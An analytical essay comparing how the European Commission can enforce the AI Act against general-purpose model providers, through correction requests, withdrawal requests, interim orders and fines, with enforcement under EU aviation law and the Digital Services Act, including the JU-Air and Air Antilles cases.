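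Once the Commission makes a request, it can set its own deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation that took effect in August, requires it to consider the facts, the interests concerned and the speed of the investigation when setting time limits under the AI Act in general. A provider can ask for an extension before the limit expires, and the Commission considers whether the reasons are sufficient and whether the delay would harm its investigation. An aviation authority also needs a satisfactory plan before it grants an extension. The Commission could ask for a plan, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

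The deadline for correcting an AI breach should depend on the breach, because a provider can publish a missing document within days, while retraining a model to remove a dangerous capability may take months. Aviation has the same difficulty and deals with it by setting a maximum initial period that the authority can shorten or extend. The Commission could adopt a similar practice without a change to the law.

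The Act doesn't require a root-cause analysis either. If a provider launched a model without testing whether it could help with cyberattacks, the immediate correction would be to run the test. That wouldn't show why the provider's release process allowed the launch, or whether the next model will have the same gap. The Commission could ask about this in a dialogue, or accept a commitment to change the release process, but it has to think of doing so each time.

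Escalation is also discretionary. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission may impose a fine, ask for a stronger measure, or do neither. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce vague, non-binding assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them. This prediction is plausible, but he made it in May 2026, before the powers applied. An airline can't draw the same conclusion from a friendly meeting with its inspector, because missing its deadline still has a legal consequence.

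### Why Article 93(1)(a) leaves out Article 55

Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. This is odd, because those duties concern the most serious harms and apply "in addition to" the others, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

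Read literally, point (a) lets the Commission ask a provider to write its missing documentation, but not to carry out a missing risk assessment. For systemic risks, the Commission has to use point (b), which requires an evaluation under Article 92 first. According to Christoph, the AI Office can conduct one if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office then has to obtain access to the model, test it and arrive at a serious and substantiated concern. In the cyberattack example, the Commission could request mitigation only after the Office had done much of the testing that the provider skipped.

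The legislators plausibly intended this. Mitigation measures may force a provider to change a model that millions of people use, so it makes sense to require evidence of a real risk before the Commission can demand them. Publishing a summary takes much less work, and an official can see that it is missing without testing anything.

But this explanation doesn't work for all of Article 55. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. If a provider fails to report an incident, evaluating the model would reveal little about that failure, and the obvious remedy is to send the report. Sending a report may not even count as a "mitigation measure". For these duties, the omission looks more like an oversight. The July 2026 amendments left the wording unchanged, perhaps because the legislators were content with it or because nobody raised the issue.

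Published legal commentary has tended to overlook the gap. Christoph summarises the power as one to make a provider comply with its obligations, and Wilson Sonsini refers to "corrective or risk-mitigation measures", but neither distinguishes Article 55 from the other duties. Article 88 gives their broader reading some support because it grants the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55 (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). A provider could reply that a general power to enforce doesn't remove the specific conditions in Article 93, and this seems the stronger argument if the Commission relies on point (a) alone.

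The Commission has several ways around the problem. It can fine a provider for infringing Article 55 without requesting a measure first. It can use Article 53 indirectly, because the technical documentation must include the results of the provider's evaluations, and a provider that ran no tests will have trouble completing it. It can also accept commitments, since Article 93(3) doesn't make them depend on an evaluation, and a provider that wants to avoid months of testing by outside experts may be willing to offer some. Point (c), which covers withdrawing the model, doesn't mention an evaluation either, even though the text explicitly requires one for requests to mitigate a risk.

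None of these is as simple as an aviation authority's letter requesting correction. This difference matters most when a provider of a systemic-risk model disputes the breach and refuses to offer commitments. The Commission must then choose between a lengthy evaluation, a fine and a much more drastic measure.

### When commitments fail

The Commission can return to a case that it has closed. Under Article 6(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, closing proceedings doesn't prevent it from reopening them, including when:

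- the measures it requested are ineffective;
- the provider doesn't respect its binding commitments;
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model change significantly.

The provision mistakenly refers to measures requested under Article 93(3). That paragraph concerns commitments, while the Commission requests measures under Article 93(1). A provider might try to exploit this error but would probably fail, because the word "including" shows that the list isn't complete.

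The case is harder if the Commission accepts commitments before opening proceedings, which it is allowed to do, because there would then be nothing to reopen. The Commission could open proceedings for the first time, but the provider might object that the earlier decision had declared no further grounds for action. The sensible reading is that this declaration holds only while the provider keeps its commitments, but this isn't explicit in Article 93.

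It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider just for breaking a commitment. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a provider could argue that it had offered the commitment without any request. The Commission might then have to prove the original infringement of Article 55, a task the commitment had allowed it to avoid. It could reduce this risk by continuing to collect evidence while the commitment is in force.

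Time is less of a problem, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A provider therefore can't escape a fine by prolonging the talks for a year or two.

The reopening rule is better than its aviation counterpart in one respect, because the Commission can reopen a case if a measure was ineffective, even if the provider did everything asked of it. ARO.GEN.350 has no comparable provision for closed findings. If Alder Air's new software stopped blocking untrained crew the following year, the authority would have to issue a new finding, and at level 2 the airline could have another three months to correct it.

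## Restricting or stopping the activity

Once an airline has a level 1 finding, whether for a serious breach or a missed deadline, its authority must immediately restrict its activities. The European Commission can request that a provider take an AI model off the EU market or, in urgent cases, order it to. The law doesn't require the Commission to do either, and an industry association argues that the Commission had no right to give itself the power to issue orders.

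### What a level 1 finding obliges the authority to do

Under the version of ARO.GEN.350 that the UK CAA applies, the authority must first take "immediate and appropriate action to prohibit or limit activities". It might stop flights with one type of aircraft or, as in the Alder Air example, keep crew without valid records off the roster. If appropriate, it must also revoke the certificate, or limit or suspend all or part of it, depending on the extent of the finding.

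The authority must act, but it can choose the measure, because the rule doesn't prescribe particular measures for particular types of breach. The measure lasts until the airline has corrected the breach, so the airline knows from the start what will end it. This condition makes sense for a limitation or suspension, but less so for revocation, because an airline whose certificate has been revoked needs a new one to fly again.

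Some limitations are very narrow, removing only the part of the operation that worries the authority and leaving the airline in business. On 30 September 2010, Germany limited the certificate of Advance Air to exclude a single aircraft, identified by its registration, according to the national measures listed on EU Monitor. Spain's authority renewed the certificate of the airline Flightline after the company had taken corrective action, but excluded one aircraft type, the Metro III, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1197/2011* (2011).

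Revocation can come too late to affect anyone's safety, even though it sounds like the harshest measure. Greece revoked Hellas Jet's certificate on 2 November 2010, six months after the airline had stopped operating.

### JU-Air after the crash of 2018

Switzerland isn't an EU member, but it must follow EU aviation rules. One Swiss operator, JU-Air, faced almost every kind of restriction within a year. It sold sightseeing flights in Junkers Ju 52s, three-engined aircraft from the Second World War era. It carried about 13,000 passengers a year, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Annex A1.17 of the final report concerning HB-HOT*. On 4 August 2018, one of its three aircraft, HB-HOT, crashed in the Alps, killing all 20 people on board.

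Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) first restricted how JU-Air could fly. According to the STSB's final report, FOCA ruled on 16 August that the aircraft must carry data loggers and, except during take-off and landing, stay at least 1,000 feet above uninhabited areas and 2,000 feet above inhabited ones. Passengers had to stay belted in their seats, and the crews had to take a refresher course. JU-Air resumed flights the next day. According to save.ch's *Ju-52 grounded for the time being*, FOCA allowed this because it had no indications of general technical defects at that point.

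Investigators had found considerable corrosion in the wreck, and the two remaining aircraft were of the same age and had flown similar hours. So on 16 November, FOCA withdrew their certificates of airworthiness, which each aircraft needs in addition to the operator's certificate. According to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 548* (2018), JU-Air had to arrange engineering support, set up an inspection programme, inspect the aircraft and repair whatever it found before FOCA would issue a permit to fly.

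FOCA then audited JU-Air's maintenance organisation three times in early 2019 and suspended its approval for "serious and systemic deficiencies". JU-Air had to stop all work on its aircraft immediately. This made the terms of return harder to meet, since the company needed repairs that it could no longer carry out itself. Even a company that depends on its certificates may ignore an order. FOCA learned only through a later inspection that JU-Air had continued maintenance, and fined it on 15 October 2019.

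In March 2019, FOCA also banned commercial flights with historic aircraft, which it considered no longer up to current safety requirements, as The Local's *Swiss vintage Ju-52 planes banned from commercial flights* (2019) reports. According to ch-aviation's *Switzerland's JU-Air loses commercial licence*, FOCA made one exception, allowing JU-Air, once it had completed the technical measures, to carry people who had been club members for at least 30 days and knew about the extra risks.

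JU-Air never resumed commercial flights. From September 2019, new EU law barred commercial flights with aircraft that lacked a European certificate of airworthiness. FOCA announced that it would remove the remaining Ju 52s from JU-Air's air operator certificate, and the company handed back that certificate, according to STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 563* (2020). JU-Air returned its suspended maintenance approval in June 2020.

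FOCA was less firm before the crash. Its inspectors had issued level 2 findings to JU-Air's maintenance and airworthiness departments for years, several of them for the same problems with tools, spare parts and staff training. In 2013, FOCA told JU-Air to introduce a corrosion control programme by 2 October 2013, but JU-Air still had none when the aircraft crashed almost five years later. Under ARO.GEN.350, a level 2 finding becomes level 1 if the deadline is missed, and the rules for airworthiness departments have a similar purpose. The STSB nevertheless concluded that the repeated findings had no consequences and that FOCA "did not assert itself". In 2017, FOCA extended JU-Air's inspection cycle to 36 months because it found that the company met all four conditions for less frequent checks.

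The corrosion probably didn't cause the crash. The STSB found no evidence that technical defects contributed to it, and blamed the crew for flying low and slowly into a narrow valley with no way out. But it also found that JU-Air's pilots were used to breaking safety rules and that FOCA had failed to take effective action. After the accident, FOCA used its powers quickly and in sensible steps. It had held most of those powers for years before the crash, so a duty to act on a finding achieves little if the authority doesn't escalate it when it should.

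### Air Antilles and the cost of a suspension

Suspending an air operator certificate can ground an entire airline. Inspectors audited Air Antilles, a regional airline in the Caribbean, from 2 to 4 December 2025. On 9 December, the airline announced that the French authority had suspended its certificate (Voyages d'Affaires, *Air Antilles flights suspended*, 2025). All its flights stopped at midnight.

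The airline said it had some documents and organisational checks to complete and that flight safety was never in question. But the authority had identified "very significant failings" in how the airline protected passengers and staff, according to the Journal de Saint-Barth, and the audit also seems to have found that important posts were vacant. Both descriptions could be partly true, because a level 1 finding doesn't require an imminent accident. The suspension came within days of the audit, which suggests that the authority considered at least one breach serious enough for a level 1 finding.

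The suspension automatically extended to Air Antilles's operating licence, a separate permission that depends on a company's finances. France had already replaced the airline's full licence with a temporary one in April 2025 because of its poor finances, according to the Soualiga Post (2026). To fly again, the airline therefore had to satisfy the authority on safety and also prove that it had enough equity and cash for a realistic business plan, while it had no income from flights.

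Air Antilles didn't manage this. It entered court-supervised reorganisation in February 2026, and on 27 April the court rejected all the takeover bids and ordered its liquidation, as FAXINFO's *End of the line for Air Antilles, the court confirms its liquidation* (2026) reports. One group of investors had offered €200,874 and planned to keep 13 of the 116 employees. But its funding was conditional on obtaining the air operator certificate, according to the judgment published by the French Cours d'appel (2026). The authority, however, wanted evidence of funding before it let the airline fly.

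The company had been in financial trouble for months, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. Still, even a temporary suspension can put an airline without financial reserves out of business. An authority that knows this may hesitate to suspend. When the danger comes from only part of the operation, it can instead impose narrow limitations like those for Flightline and Advance Air.

### Requesting that a provider withdraw a model

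Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article's only condition is that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission doesn't have to prove an infringement first, though it would need good reasons to persuade a court that stopping the sale of a model was necessary. It would also need to explain why a milder measure, such as a restriction, was not enough.

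A request under paragraph 1 very probably binds the provider, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a refusal, and it would make no sense to fine a company for refusing something it was free to refuse. The wording does leave room for a counterargument. In the version published by the European Commission, paragraph 1 refers to requests, whereas paragraph 3 lets the Commission make a provider's commitments "binding" by a decision. A provider could argue that the legislators knew how to create a binding power and chose not to do so in paragraph 1.

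The European Commission's request to restrict or withdraw a model takes effect only if the provider cooperates. When France suspended Air Antilles' certificate, the airline lost its right to fly whether or not it agreed. If a model provider refuses a request, the model stays on sale while the Commission prepares a fine. The procedural regulation that the Commission adopted in July 2026 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings. Even after the fine, the model remains available until the provider removes it.

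The Act also leaves unclear what the three measures mean for a model. Article 3 defines "making available on the market" for both AI systems and general-purpose models, so it is reasonably clear what the Commission would be restricting. But the definitions of withdrawal and recall mention only AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its supply to further customers, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Commission can apply these definitions to models by analogy, and it has little choice, because Article 93 uses both words for models. A provider that receives a request to "recall" a model could still reasonably ask what exactly it has to do, so the Commission should spell this out in each request.

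Article 93 doesn't specify when a measure ends. Under aviation law, a restriction lasts until the problem has been successfully corrected, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule for a provider that withdraws its model. If the Commission requests a withdrawal because the provider skipped its cyberattack tests, it could state that the model may return once the provider has run the tests and reduced any risks they reveal. Without such terms, the provider has less reason to cooperate.

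### Urgent orders under Article 5(3)

The Commission can act faster under Article 5(3) of its procedural regulation, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which lets it order interim measures against a provider by decision. An EU decision binds the company it is addressed to, so there is no question, as there is with a "request", of whether compliance is voluntary. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission can use this power before a launch.

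Two conditions apply. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act. If a model is dangerous but its provider has followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

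Suppose a provider plans to publish a systemic-risk model on Friday, and on Tuesday the AI Office receives internal documents showing that nobody tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks. Failing to run this test apparently infringes Article 55. If the Commission can also show a risk of serious damage, it could order the provider to postpone the launch. Such an order is the regime's closest equivalent to refusing an airline its certificate, but the Commission has three days to build a case, and the provider doesn't have to prove anything.

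Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an order and no procedure for renewing or lifting one. It applies only before the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, and doesn't specify whether an order remains in force once they open.

### The dispute over Article 5(3)

The power was already in the draft that the Commission published for consultation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, asked the Commission to delete it. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) makes three objections:

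- An implementing regulation can't go beyond the law it implements, and the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product checks, grant such powers only for AI systems.
- Article 5(3) gives the provider no right to be heard.
- An order could affect many products built on the model and might be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models.

If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted it to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and to add the hearing rights from the Market Surveillance Regulation. The final text contains neither. The Commission did make other concessions, such as raising the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21 and letting providers raise concerns about the experts who evaluate their models.

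The most serious objection concerns the regulation's legal basis. The regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. Article 5(3) of the regulation also applies before the proceedings covered by Article 101(6) begin. Recitals normally explain each part of an EU law, but the regulation's recitals don't explain Article 5(3).

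Other EU laws make the omission more noticeable. Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, expressly lets the Commission order interim measures against the largest platforms and search engines. Each order requires urgency and a prima facie finding, and applies for a specified period. The Digital Markets Act and the EU's main competition regulation contain similar powers. All three laws grant the power directly rather than through an implementing regulation. The Parliament and the Council could have written a similar power into the AI Act. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about border guards at sea, the Court of Justice held that the legislators must themselves decide when to give officials powers that seriously interfere with people's rights.

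The Commission's best reply is *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition regulation of the time didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end an infringement could become ineffective if too much damage occurred before the final decision. The legislators added an express power to the competition rules only in 2002. An express power in one law therefore doesn't prove that the Commission lacks an implied power under another.

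The Commission can rely on *Camera Care* only if there is a final power to protect. The power to request a withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c) is a much better candidate than the power to fine, which needs no protection because the Commission can fine a provider just as well if the model has been on sale in the meantime. On this view, the Act already allows the Commission to have a model taken off the market, and Article 5(3) of the regulation only arranges how to do this in an emergency. Article 93 is explicitly about models, which also answers the claim that the Act has such powers only for AI systems.

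Linking the two provisions would solve another problem for the Commission. The list of conduct it can fine under Article 101 includes failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, but not disobeying an interim order. If Article 5(3) were a separate power, a provider could ignore an order and argue that the Act sets no fine for doing so.

The objection about hearings is weaker than it looks, because Article 94 of the AI Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Those rights include at least ten working days to comment before a measure is taken. If urgency makes this impossible, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The grounds of urgency in Article 5(3) closely follow the wording of that exception, so whoever drafted them probably had Article 18 in mind. The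 Commission could easily have referred to Article 18 and would have avoided much of the criticism by doing so.

CCIA Europe has the better argument if Article 5(3) is a free-standing power to order whatever the Commission thinks necessary. The provision is defensible, though a court could still strike it down, if the Commission uses it only to bring forward a measure it could have requested under Article 93. A careful order would therefore cite Article 93(1)(c), last for a fixed period and give the provider a hearing, however short. The provider could still challenge the order in the EU courts and argue that Article 5(3) is invalid. It would normally have to comply in the meantime, unless the court suspended the order.

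### What stopping a model means in practice

A provider's options for stopping a model depend mainly on who holds its weights, which are needed to run it. Many providers keep the weights on their own servers, or on a cloud company's, and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The table applies the three measures in Article 93(1)(c) to both cases, using the Act's definitions for AI systems by analogy.

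| Measure | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | Switch off a feature, or serve only approved customers | Offer further downloads only to approved users |
| **Withdraw** | Stop supplying the model in the EU | Remove the files from the provider's download pages |
| **Recall** | Cut off everyone in the EU who still has access | Ask everyone with a copy to delete it |

For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because the model runs on the provider's servers and customers have no copy to return. The provider can block EU accounts within hours if it wants to. Some people will disguise their location to get around the block, but most businesses won't, and the provider can close the accounts of those it detects.

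Restricting an activity may often be better than stopping it, for the same reason that Germany excluded one aircraft from a certificate and not the whole fleet. To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the provider could disable the model's ability to run code or limit that ability to security researchers it has vetted. FOCA's exception for JU-Air's club members similarly kept a risky activity open to people who understood it. The comparison is limited because passengers on an old aircraft mostly risk their own lives, while the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. FOCA faced a small version of this problem with people on the ground, and was also considering restrictions on flights over populated areas.

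Products built on the model are harder to deal with, and CCIA Europe is right that the effects could be wide. If a company uses a hosted model to answer customers' questions or sort medical documents, that part of its product stops working when the provider cuts off access. The company can switch to another model, but it has to adapt its instructions and test the product again, which may take weeks. The Commission addresses its request or order to the provider, so these companies have no say unless the Commission asks them.

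That is a good reason for a notice period when the risk allows one, or for an exception for existing business customers, but not for ruling out stopping a model altogether. Authorities ground airlines even though passengers have booked flights. However, passengers can usually travel with another airline the next day, and the more products depend on a single model, the more reluctant the Commission will be to stop it.

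Once a provider has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The provider can delete the files from its page, stop issuing updates and ask other websites to remove their copies. It can't delete the copies on private computers or the modified versions that others have made, and it can't check whether people delete them. A model inside a phone app is a partial exception, because the app's maker can often disable it with an update.

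CCIA Europe's point about open-source models is therefore correct for recalls, but it doesn't apply to an order before publication, which the provider can follow simply by not uploading the weights. For open models, this makes Article 5(3) far more useful than Article 93(1)(c), even though Article 5(3) has a weaker legal basis. However, the Commission may not find out in time. A provider's notification of a systemic-risk model may reach it months before the launch or only days before, and the Commission would then have to discover an apparent infringement and adopt a decision before the upload.

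## Setting a fine that deters

If the Commission learns of a breach only after a model has gone on sale, it can still fine the provider. For the largest technology groups, the maximum fine would be billions of euros. But a provider tempted to break a rule will also consider how likely a fine is and how close to the maximum it would be. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so its record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to how it may use the power.

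### What Article 101 allows

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's published text. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. One with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the fine has to be proportionate and the Commission is unlikely to go that far for an ordinary breach.

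Article 101 requires intention or negligence for a fine but doesn't define either. In EU competition law, a company meets the same condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if it didn't realise this was illegal. If the courts apply similar reasoning to the AI Act, a provider that skipped a required test couldn't escape a fine by claiming it had misread Article 55.

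Article 101 also leaves open whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. The DSA raises the same question. When the European Commission fined the social media platform X, its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) treated X's Irish subsidiary, two parent companies and Elon Musk as one provider. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission borrowed this approach from competition law, which presumes that a company controls any subsidiary it wholly owns. If the Commission took the same approach under the AI Act, a technology group couldn't lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

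The Commission has a lot of freedom to set the fine within the ceiling. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but there is no set amount for particular breaches. Article 101 lists nature, gravity and duration as factors but not repetition, which the DSA includes. The Commission could presumably still treat a repeated breach as a graver one.

It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. These commitments presumably lower the fine, which gives providers a reason to sign the Code. They probably won't help a provider that breaks them. If a signatory promised to test its models for cyberattack risks and then didn't, its signature would be evidence that it knew what it was supposed to do.

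### From preliminary findings to the courts

Once the European Commission has opened proceedings and sent its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file. Under the procedural regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents, but they may not share the contents with the provider.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about how to evaluate a model, but the provider can request an extension and will usually know the main issues from earlier requests for information.

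If a breach continues, the five-year limit for imposing a fine starts only when the breach ends, so a provider that never publishes its training summary remains at risk of a fine for as long as the summary is missing. Time the case spends in court extends the normal ten-year maximum. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine, and this period can also restart.

A provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction over it. This means the courts can replace the Commission's amount with their own, as well as review whether the decision was lawful. They may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

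### Fines on holders of EASA certificates

EU aviation law has a higher ceiling for fines but makes them much harder to impose. Article 84 of the EU's aviation regulation lets the Commission fine a company up to 4% of its annual income or turnover if the company holds a certificate from EASA or has made a declaration to it. The Commission can do this only if EASA requests it and the other measures in aviation law are "inadequate or disproportionate". As under the AI Act, the company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

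Article 84 mainly concerns organisations that EASA certifies itself, such as aircraft designers, maintenance companies based outside Europe and foreign airlines that fly to the EU. Most European airlines are outside this system because national authorities issue their certificates and national law governs their fines.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 646/2012* (2012) sets out the detailed procedure and is still in force, although the EU has since replaced the aviation law it implements. EASA first notifies the company of the alleged breach and sets a period for voluntary compliance. If the company complies in time, EASA must close the case without a fine. Otherwise EASA sends its objections, considers the company's reply, holds a hearing if the company wants one, and proposes the amount of the fine to the European Commission. EASA has 12 months from the first notification to finish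 its report.

The regulation also lists more factors than Article 101. The Commission must consider, for example, whether the company cooperated, whether it acted in good faith or deceived anyone, how often it committed the breach, and whether it has received sanctions before.

The recitals describe fines as a "supplementary tool" that allows a more flexible and graduated response than withdrawing a certificate. Fines make sense for breaches that are too serious to ignore but don't justify grounding anyone. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever imposed such a fine. Even if it hasn't, certificate holders have a strong reason to comply, because EASA can limit, suspend or revoke their certificates.

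The rule on voluntary compliance would work badly under the AI Act. An aviation company that corrects a breach only after EASA writes to it avoids the fine, but it still depends on its certificate and faces regular inspections. A model provider has no certificate to lose, so if it could escape every fine by correcting the problem when the Commission noticed it, it would have little financial reason to comply earlier.

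### The missing daily penalty

Article 84 also allows periodic penalty payments, which accrue daily until the company complies. Each day's payment can be up to 2.5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, so a full year of payments can add up to 2.5% of annual income or turnover, on top of any fine. Regulation 646/2012 also sets a smaller daily penalty of up to 0.5% of average daily turnover for companies that withhold information from an inquiry or give misleading answers.

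Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but very probably doesn't let the Commission impose them. The term appears only once, in the sentence about fixing the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The sentence that gives the Commission its power and the paragraph on court review cover only fines. In Article 84 of the aviation regulation, the equivalent provisions expressly include periodic penalties.

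The Commission could reply that the term would have no purpose in Article 101 unless the legislators meant to allow such penalties. Its procedural regulation also uses the term, in the rules on limitation periods. But an implementing regulation can't add a penalty to the Act, and a court is unlikely to accept that a passing reference lets the Commission charge companies money every day. The legislators may have left the term in from an earlier draft.

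The gap matters most when a provider refuses to cooperate. If the AI Office requests a provider's cyberattack test results and the provider withholds them, the Commission can fine it, but only after sending preliminary findings and waiting for a reply. If the provider pays the fine and still withholds the results, the Commission has to start again. A longer refusal may lead to a larger fine, since duration is one of the factors, but the fine doesn't grow automatically and can't exceed the ceiling.

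The DSA does give the Commission this power over the largest platforms, with a maximum of 5% of average daily worldwide turnover per day. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) gives the maximum as 5% of annual turnover per day, which must be a slip, because a platform would then owe a whole year's revenue after 20 days. The simplest solution would be for legislators to add a similar power to Article 101 of the AI Act.

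### A fine compared with lost sales

One way to judge the size of a fine is to compare it with the revenue a company would lose if it had to stop selling. If turnover is spread evenly over the year, the maximum fine of 3% equals 10.95 days of worldwide sales. If the Commission has a model taken off the EU market, the provider loses only that model's EU sales. If those sales make up a share *s* of its worldwide turnover, the lost revenue equals the maximum fine after 10.95/*s* days.

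| EU share of turnover | Days of withdrawal that cost as much revenue as the maximum fine | Revenue lost in a full year, compared with the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 110 | 3.3 times |
| **20%** | 55 | 6.7 times |
| **30%** | 37 | 10 times |

For a provider with a 20% share, a withdrawal of less than about eight weeks would therefore cost less in lost revenue than the maximum fine. A year-long withdrawal would cost nearly seven times the maximum fine.

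A grounded airline loses revenue much faster, because it can't sell commercial flights anywhere. The maximum fine for EASA certificate holders is 4% of annual turnover, or 14.6 days' worth. Air Antilles couldn't fly for about 139 days between its suspension in December 2025 and the court's liquidation order in April 2026. If its sales were spread evenly over the year, those days would account for 38% of annual revenue, more than nine times the maximum fine.

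These comparisons use revenue, but companies care more about profit. A fine reduces profit by its full amount, whereas a provider that stops serving EU customers also saves some costs, such as electricity and computing power. If it saves 50 cents for every euro of lost sales, a provider with a 20% EU share would have to stay off the market for about 110 days, not 55, to lose as much profit as it would from the maximum fine. It may save less if it has already paid for its data centres. A withdrawal can also cost the provider more than the revenue it loses during those days, because some customers will switch to a competitor and never return.

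The provider's other businesses can reverse the result. A group with a worldwide turnover of €300 billion might earn only €2 billion a year from its model in the EU. If the whole group's turnover counts, the maximum fine is €9 billion, or four and a half years of the model's EU sales. Such a group might prefer to withdraw the model, while a company that sells little else would probably prefer to pay the fine.

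Growth also shrinks the maximum fine relative to a provider's current revenue, because the ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of current revenue, or less than four days of sales. A slow procedure partly corrects this if the ceiling is based on the year before the decision, as in the aviation regulation, because it then rises as the company's turnover grows while the Commission investigates.

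### The record under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is a good comparison because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, which don't need a licence either. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, much as Article 55 of the AI Act requires for models. The DSA's maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage. The Commission had imposed three DSA fines by July 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

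| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| **Temu** | October 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 | €200 million |
| **AliExpress** | March 2024 | June 2025 | July 2026 | €550 million |

The three cases took about 24, 19 and 28 months from opening to decision. Others have taken longer. For example, the Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

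X's case should have been one of the easier ones. The Commission objected to the blue "verified" checkmark that X sold without properly checking anyone's identity, to an unusable database of advertisements, and to obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. Anyone could see much of this from outside the company. Users of the database had to wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one. As Fabbri notes, the Commission called the alleged infringements "self-explanatory", yet it still needed almost two years. A case about whether a provider tested its model well enough for dangerous capabilities would be more technical and could easily take longer.

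Temu's case is closer to the AI Act, because the breach was a poor risk assessment. The online marketplace had relied on general information about its industry and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). To show this, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and some of the baby toys had parts that could choke a child. The AI Office could build a similar case by running its own evaluation of a model and comparing the results with the provider's assessment.

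AliExpress, another marketplace, neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The fine was the largest so far, even though the Commission counted the DSA's newness as a mitigating factor, according to Retail Insight Network's *EU fines AliExpress €550m*. The first providers fined under the AI Act will probably argue that newness should count in their favour too, since that law is even newer.

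Although the fines are large sums, they are small percentages of turnover. Temu's was about 0.4% of its owner's turnover, according to the website Moedani, whose estimate is consistent with the owner's revenue of about $55 billion. That is a fifteenth of the 6% maximum. The same fraction of the AI Act's 3% ceiling would be 0.2% of turnover, or about 17 and a half hours of worldwide sales. One case can't establish a rate, and the AliExpress fine suggests that the Commission is becoming stricter. Still, a provider that used the 3% ceiling to predict its fine would probably greatly overestimate it.

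### Compliance after the fine

Each of the three fines came with an order to correct the breach. X had 60 working days to deal with the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan for the advertising database and researchers' access, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025).

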